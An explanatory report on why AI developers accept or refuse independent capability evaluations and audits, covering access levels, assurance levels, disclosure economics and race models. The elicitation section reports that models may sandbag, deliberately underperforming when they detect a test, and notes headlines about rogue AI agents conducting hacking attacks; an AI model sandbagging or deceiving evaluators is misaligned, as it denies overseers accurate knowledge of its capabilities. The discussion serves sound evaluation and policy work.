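# Why AI Developers Accept or Refuse Independent Capability Evaluations and Audits

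## What does a developer agree to when it accepts an independent evaluation?

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train their own general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 several of them have let outsiders test new models, often in the weeks before release, and a few have let outsiders compare the company's safety claims with internal evidence. Other developers have allowed much less outside access. Most of these arrangements have been voluntary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that they rest on private contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. A company that announces an independent evaluation may have agreed to a few days of queries to a nearly finished model, or to months of access to its records and staff.

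### Tests, checks and audits

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or describes a model or the organisation behind it. Verification is narrower: someone takes one specific claim, such as the amount of computing power that went into a training run, and finds out whether it is true. In an audit, a qualified outsider examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims in a systematic way, so that other people can rely on the conclusion. The audits that Brundage and colleagues want for leading developers also require non-public information. By that standard, they wrote in January 2026, the practice did not yet exist, although they counted a few recent reviews as early examples of its weakest grade. In September 2026 there was still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier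 AI development?*

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The term includes tests of mathematics and programming, but the contested evaluations test for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the usual subjects: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI research done by a model on its own. Many of these tests are fixed sets of questions or hacking exercises. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a looser method, in which biology experts tried their own scenarios on a model and scored how much its guidance would help a novice.

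The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that goes into getting a model to show its full ability. Developers train their released models to refuse dangerous requests, so an evaluator may record a refusal without learning whether the model is able to do the task. OpenAI has therefore given some evaluators temporary access to "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful. A model may also underperform on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Sometimes an evaluator can catch this only by reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes its answer. Poor elicitation leads to false negatives, where the test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. A capability evaluation can therefore show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but it can't rule out a higher one.

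### Kinds of access and kinds of evaluator

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) splits access into parts that a developer can grant separately: what evaluators may do with the model, what they may know about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access also gives them some internal information, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can inspect all of the model's internal workings and train it further to see what it can then do. Each step gives evaluators better evidence but exposes more of the developer's proprietary information. A skilled outsider can work out details of a model's size and design from the word probabilities alone.

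The access labels are not defined consistently. Charnock and colleagues allow the chain of thought under black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list it under grey-box, so two developers that both report "grey-box" testing may have given evaluators different access.

An auditor's access can extend beyond the model to documents and staff. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors read incident reports, records of release decisions and internal risk assessments, and interview the people who wrote them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to people matters most, and that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none.

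The most visible limit developers have placed on evaluators is time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an evaluator specialising in deceptive AI behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave any outside evaluator before release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), although the models provided included helpful-only versions.

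The evaluators are few and mostly small. Among the non-profits, METR tests how well models work on their own, and SecureBio tests for biological risk. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at 21 to 50 people and Apollo's at 15 to 20. Commercial evaluators include Irregular, a security company that has tested OpenAI's models for offensive cyber ability. Government evaluators include UK AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, and the smaller US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK and US both belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which works on common methods of measurement (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, though rivals, have also assessed each other's models.

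OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and states that no payment depends on the result. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations but does take free access and computing credit from developers, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's goodwill to see the next unreleased model.

### The decisions inside a yes

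A developer first decides whether to take part at all. Refusing cannot prevent outside testing of a model that is available to the public. METR has evaluated several models from two Chinese families, DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. A developer can withhold only what the public does not get: unreleased models, versions without safeguards, model internals, internal documents and access to staff.

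A developer that accepts an independent evaluation chooses the evaluator and then the model to be evaluated. A large developer keeps many models at once, including research versions, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where auditors correctly find the flagship product well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that it intends to release, and it offers deeper access where it judges that the evaluation requires it.

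The developer also agrees to when the testing happens. Evaluators can test an early checkpoint (a saved copy of a model still in development), the finished model shortly before release, or the released product. Early testing gives the developer time to fix what the evaluators find, but the model may change afterwards, so the results may no longer apply. The depth of access and the number of days are separate choices, so a developer can, for example, grant deep access for only a few days.

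The last term is control over publication. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, the outputs of an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information, and an evaluator needs written approval before publishing work that draws on them. OpenAI describes this as a review for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its grounds for refusing. A redaction right is milder, because the developer can remove information from a report but can't block its publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept such a right in the plan he announced in September 2026 for evaluators working inside the company.

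Evaluators also withhold information. Canada's AI safety institute, in a piece that UK AISI summarises, argues for being open about purpose and method while withholding hazardous test questions and techniques for defeating safeguards. A published evaluation may therefore omit the developer's secrets, the evaluator's, or both. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, separates the two cases and also distinguishes two jobs that outsiders do, which require different access from the developer. Some outsiders need access to the model because they generate facts, for instance by running a test for cyberattack skills. Others mostly need documents because they analyse evidence the developer has already produced, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck thinks the literature, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, too often treats these as one job.

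A developer can answer yes to most of these questions and still concede little. Even if evaluators get weeks of deep access to the right model, outsiders learn little when the company can stop the report. Full freedom to publish is also of little use if the evaluators had only four days to test the model.

### Two views of how far outsiders should reach

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The more confidence outsiders need, the higher the level and the more access the developer gives.

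At AAL-1, a small team of auditors examines one system, typically for a few weeks. The developer gives the auditors query access to several versions of the model, shows them the chain of thought, and lets them switch off the filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. It also provides an organisation chart and written statements about training, and makes key staff available. The auditors take those statements largely on trust. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but they will miss abilities that need sophisticated elicitation and any system they weren't told about.

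An audit at AAL-2 takes months, and auditors base their conclusions on evidence they gather themselves. The developer gives them access to samples of its logs, records of how it allocated computing power, past incidents, and its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). Auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own tests and interview staff across departments to learn whether practice matches policy. They can catch negligence and tell when the developer has reported only favourable results. But they still assume the developer isn't deceiving them, so they would miss a secret training run.

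At AAL-3, auditors gain the right to examine anything that concerns them. They stay for years, have white-box access to every model, and read internal messages about safety. They also check the developer's computing power against the work it reports, which would expose a large undisclosed training run. At AAL-4, the auditors assume that the developer is trying to cheat. Several independent teams inspect buildings at short notice, take hardware apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and envision uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

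Their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. In January 2026 they judged only AAL-1 immediately achievable and recommended it as the minimum for all developers near the front of the field, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. Nobody had run an audit at either of the top two levels, so the lists of what auditors would detect there are predictions.

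Developers have described a narrower role for outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives them three functions: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model by independent methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and developers involve them at the times and in the depth that developers expect to be most informative. If a model is far from any dangerous level of ability, a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough. The document expressly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance.

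Both camps want trade secrets protected and find qualified assessors scarce, but they disagree about who sets the scope. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, and the Forum's scheme has no equivalent. Both groups have interests at stake. The Forum represents the companies under examination, and many of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that carry out or promote such examinations, including METR and Apollo.

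### The double meaning of a high score

A single evaluation result can show that a model is both useful and dangerous. Suppose evaluators find that a model can discover and exploit software flaws without human help. A company that wants to find the flaws in its own systems before criminals do would learn that the model is worth buying, but criminals could use the same ability.

Most leading developers have adopted policies with danger thresholds, levels of capability at which the policy (or, in some places, a law) requires extra safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, when a model crosses a threshold, the developer must add protections, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it continues training or releases the model. A higher score can therefore raise both what customers will pay and what the developer must spend to sell to them. METR's "time horizon"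 is relevant to both risk and commercial value. It estimates how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, a model can complete half the time. OpenAI lists it among the outside evidence on the risks of GPT-5, and it is also a fair measure of how much work a customer could hand over.

Safeguards make a capable model less hazardous, but they don't eliminate the hazard. OpenAI has had evaluators test models both with and without mitigations. A developer would like a high score without them and a low score with them, which would suggest that the model is capable but the public cannot easily reach its dangerous abilities. However, the Forum concedes that training a model to behave well often changes it only superficially, so a determined user can still reach the harmful abilities.

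Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. If a model completes a difficult attack, that largely settles whether it can. If it fails, it may be weak, the evaluators may have failed to draw out its ability, or it may have held back. A low score reassures people worried about danger and disappoints people who want a capable model, but it is weaker evidence for both groups than a high score would be. This applies only to tests of abilities that are both useful and dangerous. If evaluators bypass a model's safeguards or find that it deceives users, the developer has no good news to offset the bad.

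The table lists what a developer may gain or lose by accepting. Most entries come from Brundage and colleagues and from Charnock and colleagues.

| Matter | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Faults and dangerous abilities come to light before release | A score crosses a danger threshold and brings extra duties |
| Credibility | A party outside the company supports its claims | Published findings contradict its claims |
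| Standing among rivals | Proof of a lead | Proof of a lag, or a lead that rivals now know about |
| Business | An edge in procurement, better insurance terms, evidence of reasonable care in court | Fees, staff time, a later release |
| Secrets | Outside advice on weak security | Leaks of designs or of ways around safeguards, know-how that evaluators carry to competitors |

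## Why does silence not expose a weak developer?

A developer that turns down an independent evaluation leaves customers and investors to guess how good its models are. They have reason to guess low, because a developer with good results would want to show them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) formalize this reasoning. Under their assumptions, every seller except the worst discloses its quality, and the worst gains nothing by staying silent, a result economists call unravelling. AI developers keep quiet about a great deal, and the weak ones don't seem to suffer for it as the argument predicts, so some of the assumptions must fail in their case.

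### The unravelling argument

Suppose that every developer has a capability score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. The developer knows its own score, while its audience of customers and investors knows only the range. The audience pays each developer whatever it believes the score to be, so a developer believed to be at 60 receives 60. (Some audiences punish a high score, but this one doesn't.)

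The argument depends on four assumptions. First, a developer can prove its score, perhaps with a trusted evaluator's help, so it can stay silent but can't lie. Second, proving the score costs nothing. Third, the audience knows that every developer has a score it could reveal. Fourth, the audience is sceptical, meaning it considers which developers would gain from silence and adjusts its beliefs to match.

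If no developer discloses its score, the audience credits each one with the average, 50. A developer with a score of 80 is then undervalued by 30, so it proves its score, as does every other developer above 50. The developers that stay silent now all score between 0 and 50, and once the audience realises this, it credits them with 25. Those between 25 and 50 then do better by disclosing, which lowers the credit for silence to 12.5. After ten such rounds, it is less than 0.05.

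The end point also follows from a single equation. Call the payment for silence S. Developers above S disclose, because they can get more by proving their scores. Those who stay silent are spread evenly between 0 and S, so their average score is S/2, and a sceptical audience pays them exactly that. Both statements hold only if

S = S/2,

which makes S zero. Only a developer with a score of 0 can stay silent without losing money, and it gets nothing either way.

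In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Buyers therefore assume the worst that a vague statement allows, just as they do with silence. Grossman also found that the result doesn't depend on competition. Buyers are equally suspicious of a monopolist, even one they have never dealt with, because they only need to consider what it would gain by hiding information. This matters for new products, which buyers understand least and which often have a single seller.

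Milgrom reached the same conclusion by comparing averages. An audience that understands how developers behave may misjudge some of them, but its payments must average 50, the true average score. No developer accepts less than its score, because it could prove that score. If any developer received more than its score, the average payment would therefore exceed 50, so every developer must receive exactly its score. If all of this held for AI, a law against false claims would be enough, without requiring developers to publish results.

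The first assumption, that developers can prove their claims, is already hard to meet. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to check. A developer's claim that its new model is its safest so far is closer to the doctor's. Grossman suggests that sellers who can't prove quality can offer a warranty against some visible failure, as a lawyer does by taking a fee only if the client wins. Buyers would then treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. But he assumes that buyers can't affect the chance of failure, and users of an AI model constantly do, through what they ask and what they connect the model to, so a full warranty is hard to write.

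Even when results can be proven, some may not reach the audience. In a second model by Milgrom, a seller has many independent pieces of evidence, but the buyer can take in only a few, so the seller reports the most favourable ones. The buyer infers that each omitted result is no better than the worst one reported, but never learns what the omitted results are. Similarly, if a developer runs fifty comparable tests and puts the best ten in its launch announcement, a careful reader can infer that the other forty results are no better than the tenth-best, but can't tell whether they are slightly worse or terrible.

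### When disclosure has a price

In 1983 the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the argument. According to Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, that cost can represent the expense of producing and verifying the information or the commercial harm of revealing it.

Set the cost at 15 and call the cut-off score T. A developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between its two options. If it discloses, it keeps T − 15. If it stays silent, it receives the average of all the silent developers, who are spread between 0 and T. So

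T − 15 = T/2, which gives T = 30.

Developers with scores above 30 disclose, while those below stay silent and receive 15 each. A silent developer with a score of 5 therefore receives three times what it is worth. One with a score of 28 receives far less than it is worth, but it stays silent too, because disclosure would leave it with only 13. In this example the cut-off is always twice the cost of disclosure, so at a cost of 50 or more nobody discloses.

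The audience's payments still average 50. Seven in ten developers spend 15 on proof, an average of 10.5 across all developers, but this spending doesn't increase the total they receive. Smith points out that a firm in this model would rather commit, before learning its results, never to disclose them. Once strong developers know their results, they disclose because the audience would otherwise confuse them with weak ones.

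For a large AI developer, the evaluator's fee is probably the smallest cost of an evaluation. Staff time, a delayed launch or a leaked design could cost much more. Smith cites evidence that companies in other industries value their secrets. Studies found that companies often redact details from the contracts they must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, even though investors know that the details exist.

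The reliability of the evidence also affects the cut-off. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes a later result of Verrecchia's: with a fixed cost, more precise information lowers the cut-off, because withholding it does the firm more damage. The example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the audience trusts a test so little that a result moves its belief only halfway from 50 towards the score. A score of 100 then earns 75, and a score of 0 earns 25. If B is the audience's belief about a developer at the cut-off, then

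B − 15 = (25 + B)/2, which gives B = 55.

A belief of 55 corresponds to a score of 60, so the share of silent developers doubles from 30% to 60%. Capability evaluations have this weakness when outsiders doubt how well the capabilities were elicited. A developer with a middling score has little reason to pay for a test that few people will believe.

### When results may not exist

Costs can't explain every case of silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price without harming its future earnings. He argued that investors may not know whether a manager has news, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea and also found that managers disclose only part of what they know.

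Remove the cost from the example, and let q be the share of developers that have results. A silent developer may have no results, in which case its true score averages 50. Or it may have a result below the cut-off T, in which case its score averages T/2. The developers without results make up 1 − q of the whole field, and those hiding a low score make up q × T/100. The audience can't tell them apart, so it pays every silent developer the weighted average:

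[(1 − q) × 50 + q × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × T/100]

A developer at the cut-off is indifferent when this payment equals T. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(1 − q)(50 − T) = qT²/200.

If half of all developers have results, the equation becomes T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and the cut-off T is about 41. If nine in ten have results, it becomes 9T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and T is about 24. Even if 99 in 100 have results, T is still about 9.

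Slight doubt about whether developers have results therefore protects many weak ones. When nine developers in ten have results, roughly two thirds of the silent ones are hiding a bad score. The audience knows this but still rates silent developers at 24, because the remaining third are ordinary developers with no results, whose true scores average 50. A silent developer with a true score of 5 is rated at almost five times that. The developers with no results lose, because they are rated at about half their average true score.

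Silence also doesn't expose a weak developer if every developer runs the test but the test is sometimes inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, by Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, describes a seller whose product tests occasionally give no clear result. The seller announces high quality when the test finds it and otherwise says nothing, so buyers can't distinguish a bad result from an inconclusive one. AI developers can similarly blame a low score on poor elicitation.

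Smith advises choosing between the two models by asking whether outsiders can be sure that the firm has the information. If they can, cost is the more likely reason for silence. The uncertain-evidence model fits cases such as drug trials, whose results arrive at times that outsiders can't predict. Both situations occur in AI. Everyone assumes that a leading developer has run the standard programming and mathematics benchmarks on its new model. But outsiders often can't tell whether it has also run a serious cyberattack test on a version without safeguards, or whether it ran one badly and discarded the result. A developer can also choose not to test, in which case q depends on its own decisions.

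Neither model explains why firms volunteer bad news. Smith notes that managers often do, and more than such models can account for. He suggests that they may want a reputation for candour, or fear that shareholders will sue if they withhold bad news. Both motives could apply to AI developers that publicly report deceptive or dangerous behaviour in their own models, so not everything a developer discloses is necessarily a boast.

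### How sceptical are real audiences?

The remaining assumption is about psychology. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested it with a laboratory game played for cash. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to another player, the receiver, or withhold it, but couldn't misreport it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high.

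This is the unravelling argument with five possible scores. Disclosure was free and receivers knew that every sender had a score, so neither of the two models above could explain why a sender stayed silent. A fully sceptical receiver should assume a silent sender had a 1, whereas one who ignores the sender's motives would guess 3, the average.

Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the numbers they weren't shown. Jin and colleagues also asked both sides about their beliefs, and found that senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average. Senders who expected more credulous guesses withheld more, so they stayed silent because they correctly expected to benefit, not because they were confused.

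In the 0-to-100 example, partial credulity has a large effect. Suppose half the audience treats silence as an average score of 50, while the other half correctly works out who is silent and pays T/2. With no cost and no doubt that results exist, the cut-off satisfies

T = ½ × 50 + ½ × T/2, which gives T = 33.

In this illustration, a third of all developers would stay silent. That share is not a finding of the experiment, which involved small numbers and small sums. Professional investors may well be harder to fool than laboratory participants.

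Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not sceptical enough of silence when they lacked repeated feedback, and that lack of feedback probably matters more for AI than the exact size of the error. Receivers who learn the true number after each round can discover that silence usually means a low one. Customers get similar feedback on ordinary usefulness, since a company that buys a weak programming model will notice within weeks, but nobody gets it on rare dangers. If a developer does not say whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, the public may never find out, or may find out only after a disaster. Weak safety evidence should therefore be easier to hide than weak performance.

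Policymakers should help customers interpret silence, according to a VoxEU column about disclosure experiments. One way would be to publish a list of the tests each developer has declined to report, but this would work only if outsiders knew which tests to ask about.

### Silence among AI developers

The best available record of what AI developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on.) It awards up to 100 points for public information about how a company builds its model, how the model works and how people use it. The first edition, in 2023, scored ten companies, and the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

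*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM led with 95. The image-generation company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI came last with 14 each, among the lowest scores in the index's history. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, neither company shared any information about its training data, the risks of its models or the steps it takes to reduce them.

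The 2025 edition added new indicators and new companies, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, so part of the fall in scores reflects a harder test and a different set of companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic. A company that doesn't take part may lose points for information it would have supplied if asked. Still, scores should have risen over the three editions if audiences punished silence as the unravelling argument requires, and they show no steady rise.

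The ranking is also hard to reconcile with the idea that silence indicates a weak developer. IBM is not a leader in model capability, yet it disclosed the most. xAI disclosed almost nothing, although the model assessed, Grok 3, was competitive with the leading models at release. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the comparison (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to lead on transparency.

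An investor who applied Grossman's rule to these companies would have badly underrated xAI. Once some strong companies stay silent for reasons of their own, silence no longer proves weakness, and a weak developer can pass for a strong one that prefers not to disclose. The mechanism is the same as in Dye's model, except that secretive strong companies take the place of companies that have no results.

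The index can't settle the matter because it doesn't measure how capable or safe the models are, or how rigorously the company tested them. Many of its points are for disclosing information about training data, computing power and effects on society. A company might withhold its data sources because it fears copyright claims, and its computing figures because rivals would learn from them. Neither choice necessarily reveals anything about how good its models are. The cost model explains this kind of silence well.

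The unravelling argument explains developers' behaviour better for headline capability. Developers routinely publish scores on well-known benchmarks when they release a model, and anyone with access to the model can check them. The results are easy to disclose, and people comment when a score on a famous benchmark is missing. The argument's assumptions roughly hold, and developers largely behave as Grossman and Milgrom would expect, including by choosing the most flattering results.

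Customers may explain part of the remaining difference. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that companies selling mainly to other businesses are much more open than the rest. The four business-focused companies earned on average around five times as many points for openness about how they build their models as the nine that sell partly or wholly to consumers. Corporate buyers can refuse to sign until a developer answers their questions, whereas individual subscribers rarely ask any. This explanation would fit the laboratory evidence on scepticism, but four companies are too few to establish it, and business-focused developers may have cleaner data to describe. Stanford HAI attributes current practice mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and finds little sign of industry-wide incentives.

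## Why would a developer with strong capabilities accept or refuse?

xAI, a strong developer, published almost nothing, although the most capable developers would be the first to prove their scores if the unravelling argument held in full. A possible reason is that a developer can't choose who reads a public result. Customers pay more for a capable model, but rivals, regulators and lawyers see the same report and may respond in ways that cost the developer money.

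### What proof can win

Customers are the most obvious audience for an independent evaluation. Brundage and colleagues argue that doubts about whether AI systems are trustworthy discourage companies from using them even where they would help, so a credible outside check could win over cautious buyers. This applies more to safety than to ordinary usefulness, because customers can judge usefulness by trying a released model, but they can't see how it behaves in rare situations or whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

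Investors seem to need less convincing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors put up that money while the deep audits Brundage and colleagues propose barely existed. An independent evaluation result might matter more to a strong developer that investors don't yet know.

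A developer's own staff can also use the findings. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish what it finds. Some staff may want reassurance, since several insiders have warned publicly that AI development is becoming dangerous. It is less clear that an outside evaluation would persuade such people to stay.

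The same agreements show government influence. OpenAI said they supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro takes this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, though OpenAI did not say so. The company did face such pressure. California had sued it that week, and Florida's attorney general had already asked a court to stop its work on its most advanced models unless a third party oversaw it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A leading developer loses much less by accepting evaluators than by stopping work.

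A developer that accepts early may also influence the rules that follow. Brundage and colleagues expect early norms on access and publication to act as "soft law" that shapes what formal oversight can later require. Some US legislators want to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. In September 2026, 25 state attorneys general went further and asked Congress for safety testing led by experts whom regulators select, and for incident investigators with direct access to company records. A developer that has already made milder arrangements work can offer them as an alternative to such proposals.

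### When customers and opponents see the same score

In the earlier examples, the audience always rewarded a high score. *Voluntary Disclosure with a Strategic Opponent* (Wagenhofer, 1990) adds an opponent, such as a potential competitor, that will harm the firm if it believes the firm is doing well enough. The firm still wants good news to raise its market price. In this model, full disclosure is always one possible equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone. But there may be other equilibria in which firms withhold some of their information, including good news.

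*Financial Disclosure Policy in an Entry Game*, by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton (1990), models a firm deciding what to disclose while another company considers entering its market. Disclosing good news raises the firm's value to investors but attracts the entrant, while disclosing bad news does the reverse. Darrough and Stoughton found that a stronger threat of competition can encourage disclosure rather than secrecy. When entry costs are low, the entrant will come in unless it sees a reason not to, so firms with bad news disclose it. The entrant can then infer that a silent firm has good news.

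An example with invented numbers shows how having two audiences can keep the strongest developers from proving their capability. Capability is again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay each developer an amount equal to what they believe its capability is. Proving a score below 80 is free, but a developer that proves a score of 80 or more loses 60, perhaps through extra safeguards, restricted sales or a rival's response.

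Let T be the payment to a silent developer. Developers between T and 80 prove their scores, because proof earns them more than T. Those below T stay silent. Suppose that everyone at 80 or above does too. The silent group then has a weak part, of width T and average T/2, and a strong part, of width 20 and average 90. Customers can't tell them apart and pay the overall average:

T = (T × T/2 + 20 × 90) ÷ (T + 20)

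Multiplying out gives T² + 40T − 3,600 = 0, so T is about 43. A developer at 100 would keep only 40 after proving its score, so it does slightly better by staying silent. A developer at 80 would keep only 20, so it does much better by staying silent. These results are consistent with the assumption that all the strong developers stay silent.

Only developers scoring between about 43 and 80 disclose. About 63% of the field stays silent, and almost a third of that group is strong. A developer with a score of 5 receives 43 because customers think it might be one of the strong ones. The strong developers are underrated as a result, but they accept this because they would lose even more by proving their strength.

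This silence is fragile because it depends on both the size of the penalty and what customers assume about silent developers. If the penalty is 50 instead of 60, a developer at 100 keeps 50 by proving its score, so it discloses and the rest of the silence unravels. Even with a penalty of 60, if customers assumed that every silent developer had a score of 0, a developer at 80 would rather disclose and keep 20 than receive nothing, and full disclosure would sustain itself, as in Wagenhofer's model. But where strong developers usually stay silent, customers have no reason to assume that a silent developer has a score of 0.

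In this example, a developer is penalized only if its strong capabilities are proven. This assumption is reasonable for penalties tied to a danger threshold. Refusing an evaluation is less effective against rivals, because they can act on suspicion, as the opponent does in Wagenhofer's model, and may suspect that a silent developer is strong.

### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

A strong result can bring restrictions, as OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for cyber ability that include "High" and, above it, "Critical". On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would receive the full cyber capabilities.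 The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The burden on OpenAI began before the designation. In August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level, and it paused internal Astra work that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

OpenAI made the designation itself, under a policy it had written, so the case can't show how a developer reacts when an outsider's test finds, against the developer's wishes, that its model has crossed a threshold. It does show that a developer could lose control over timing by allowing such a test. A company that makes the designation itself decides when to announce it and can prepare the safeguards first. An evaluator that is free to publish may announce the same conclusion at a worse time for the developer, which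 is one reason developers negotiate over publication.

The result still had commercial value despite the restrictions. OpenAI presented Astra at launch as state of the art in cybersecurity. By November it had also given customers in its Daybreak Red programme access to GPT-6 Cyber, after the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Such restrictions hurt a developer most if it relies on selling the same model to everyone.

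### Giving away methods and a lead

Evaluators with deep access can see both how good a developer's results are and how it achieved them. Under the November agreements, OpenAI will give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models. A leading developer has more to lose from a leak than one whose methods are out of date. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Outsiders can also cause trouble without leaking anything. ITPro has traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by the evaluator Irregular.

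Delay also hurts a leading developer more, because rivals catch up while its release is on hold. This may help explain why evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic could have had other reasons.

An evaluation can show rivals how far ahead a developer is, even if it leaks none of the developer's methods. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons why a company in a research race might want its rivals to know this. The company may hope to show strength and commitment, or to make cautious competitors drop out. But a rival that learns that a hard problem can be solved may try harder to solve it.

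Researchers have used models of technology races to study how this knowledge affects safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that hurts everyone equally.

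A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At the maximum enmity of 1, the team sees losing to a rival as being as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams at maximum enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

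| Capability range (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks. A careless team can then win only if all its rivals are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, a strong leader also takes risks if the runner-up is close. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. When enmity is lower and the range of capability is narrow, making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private.

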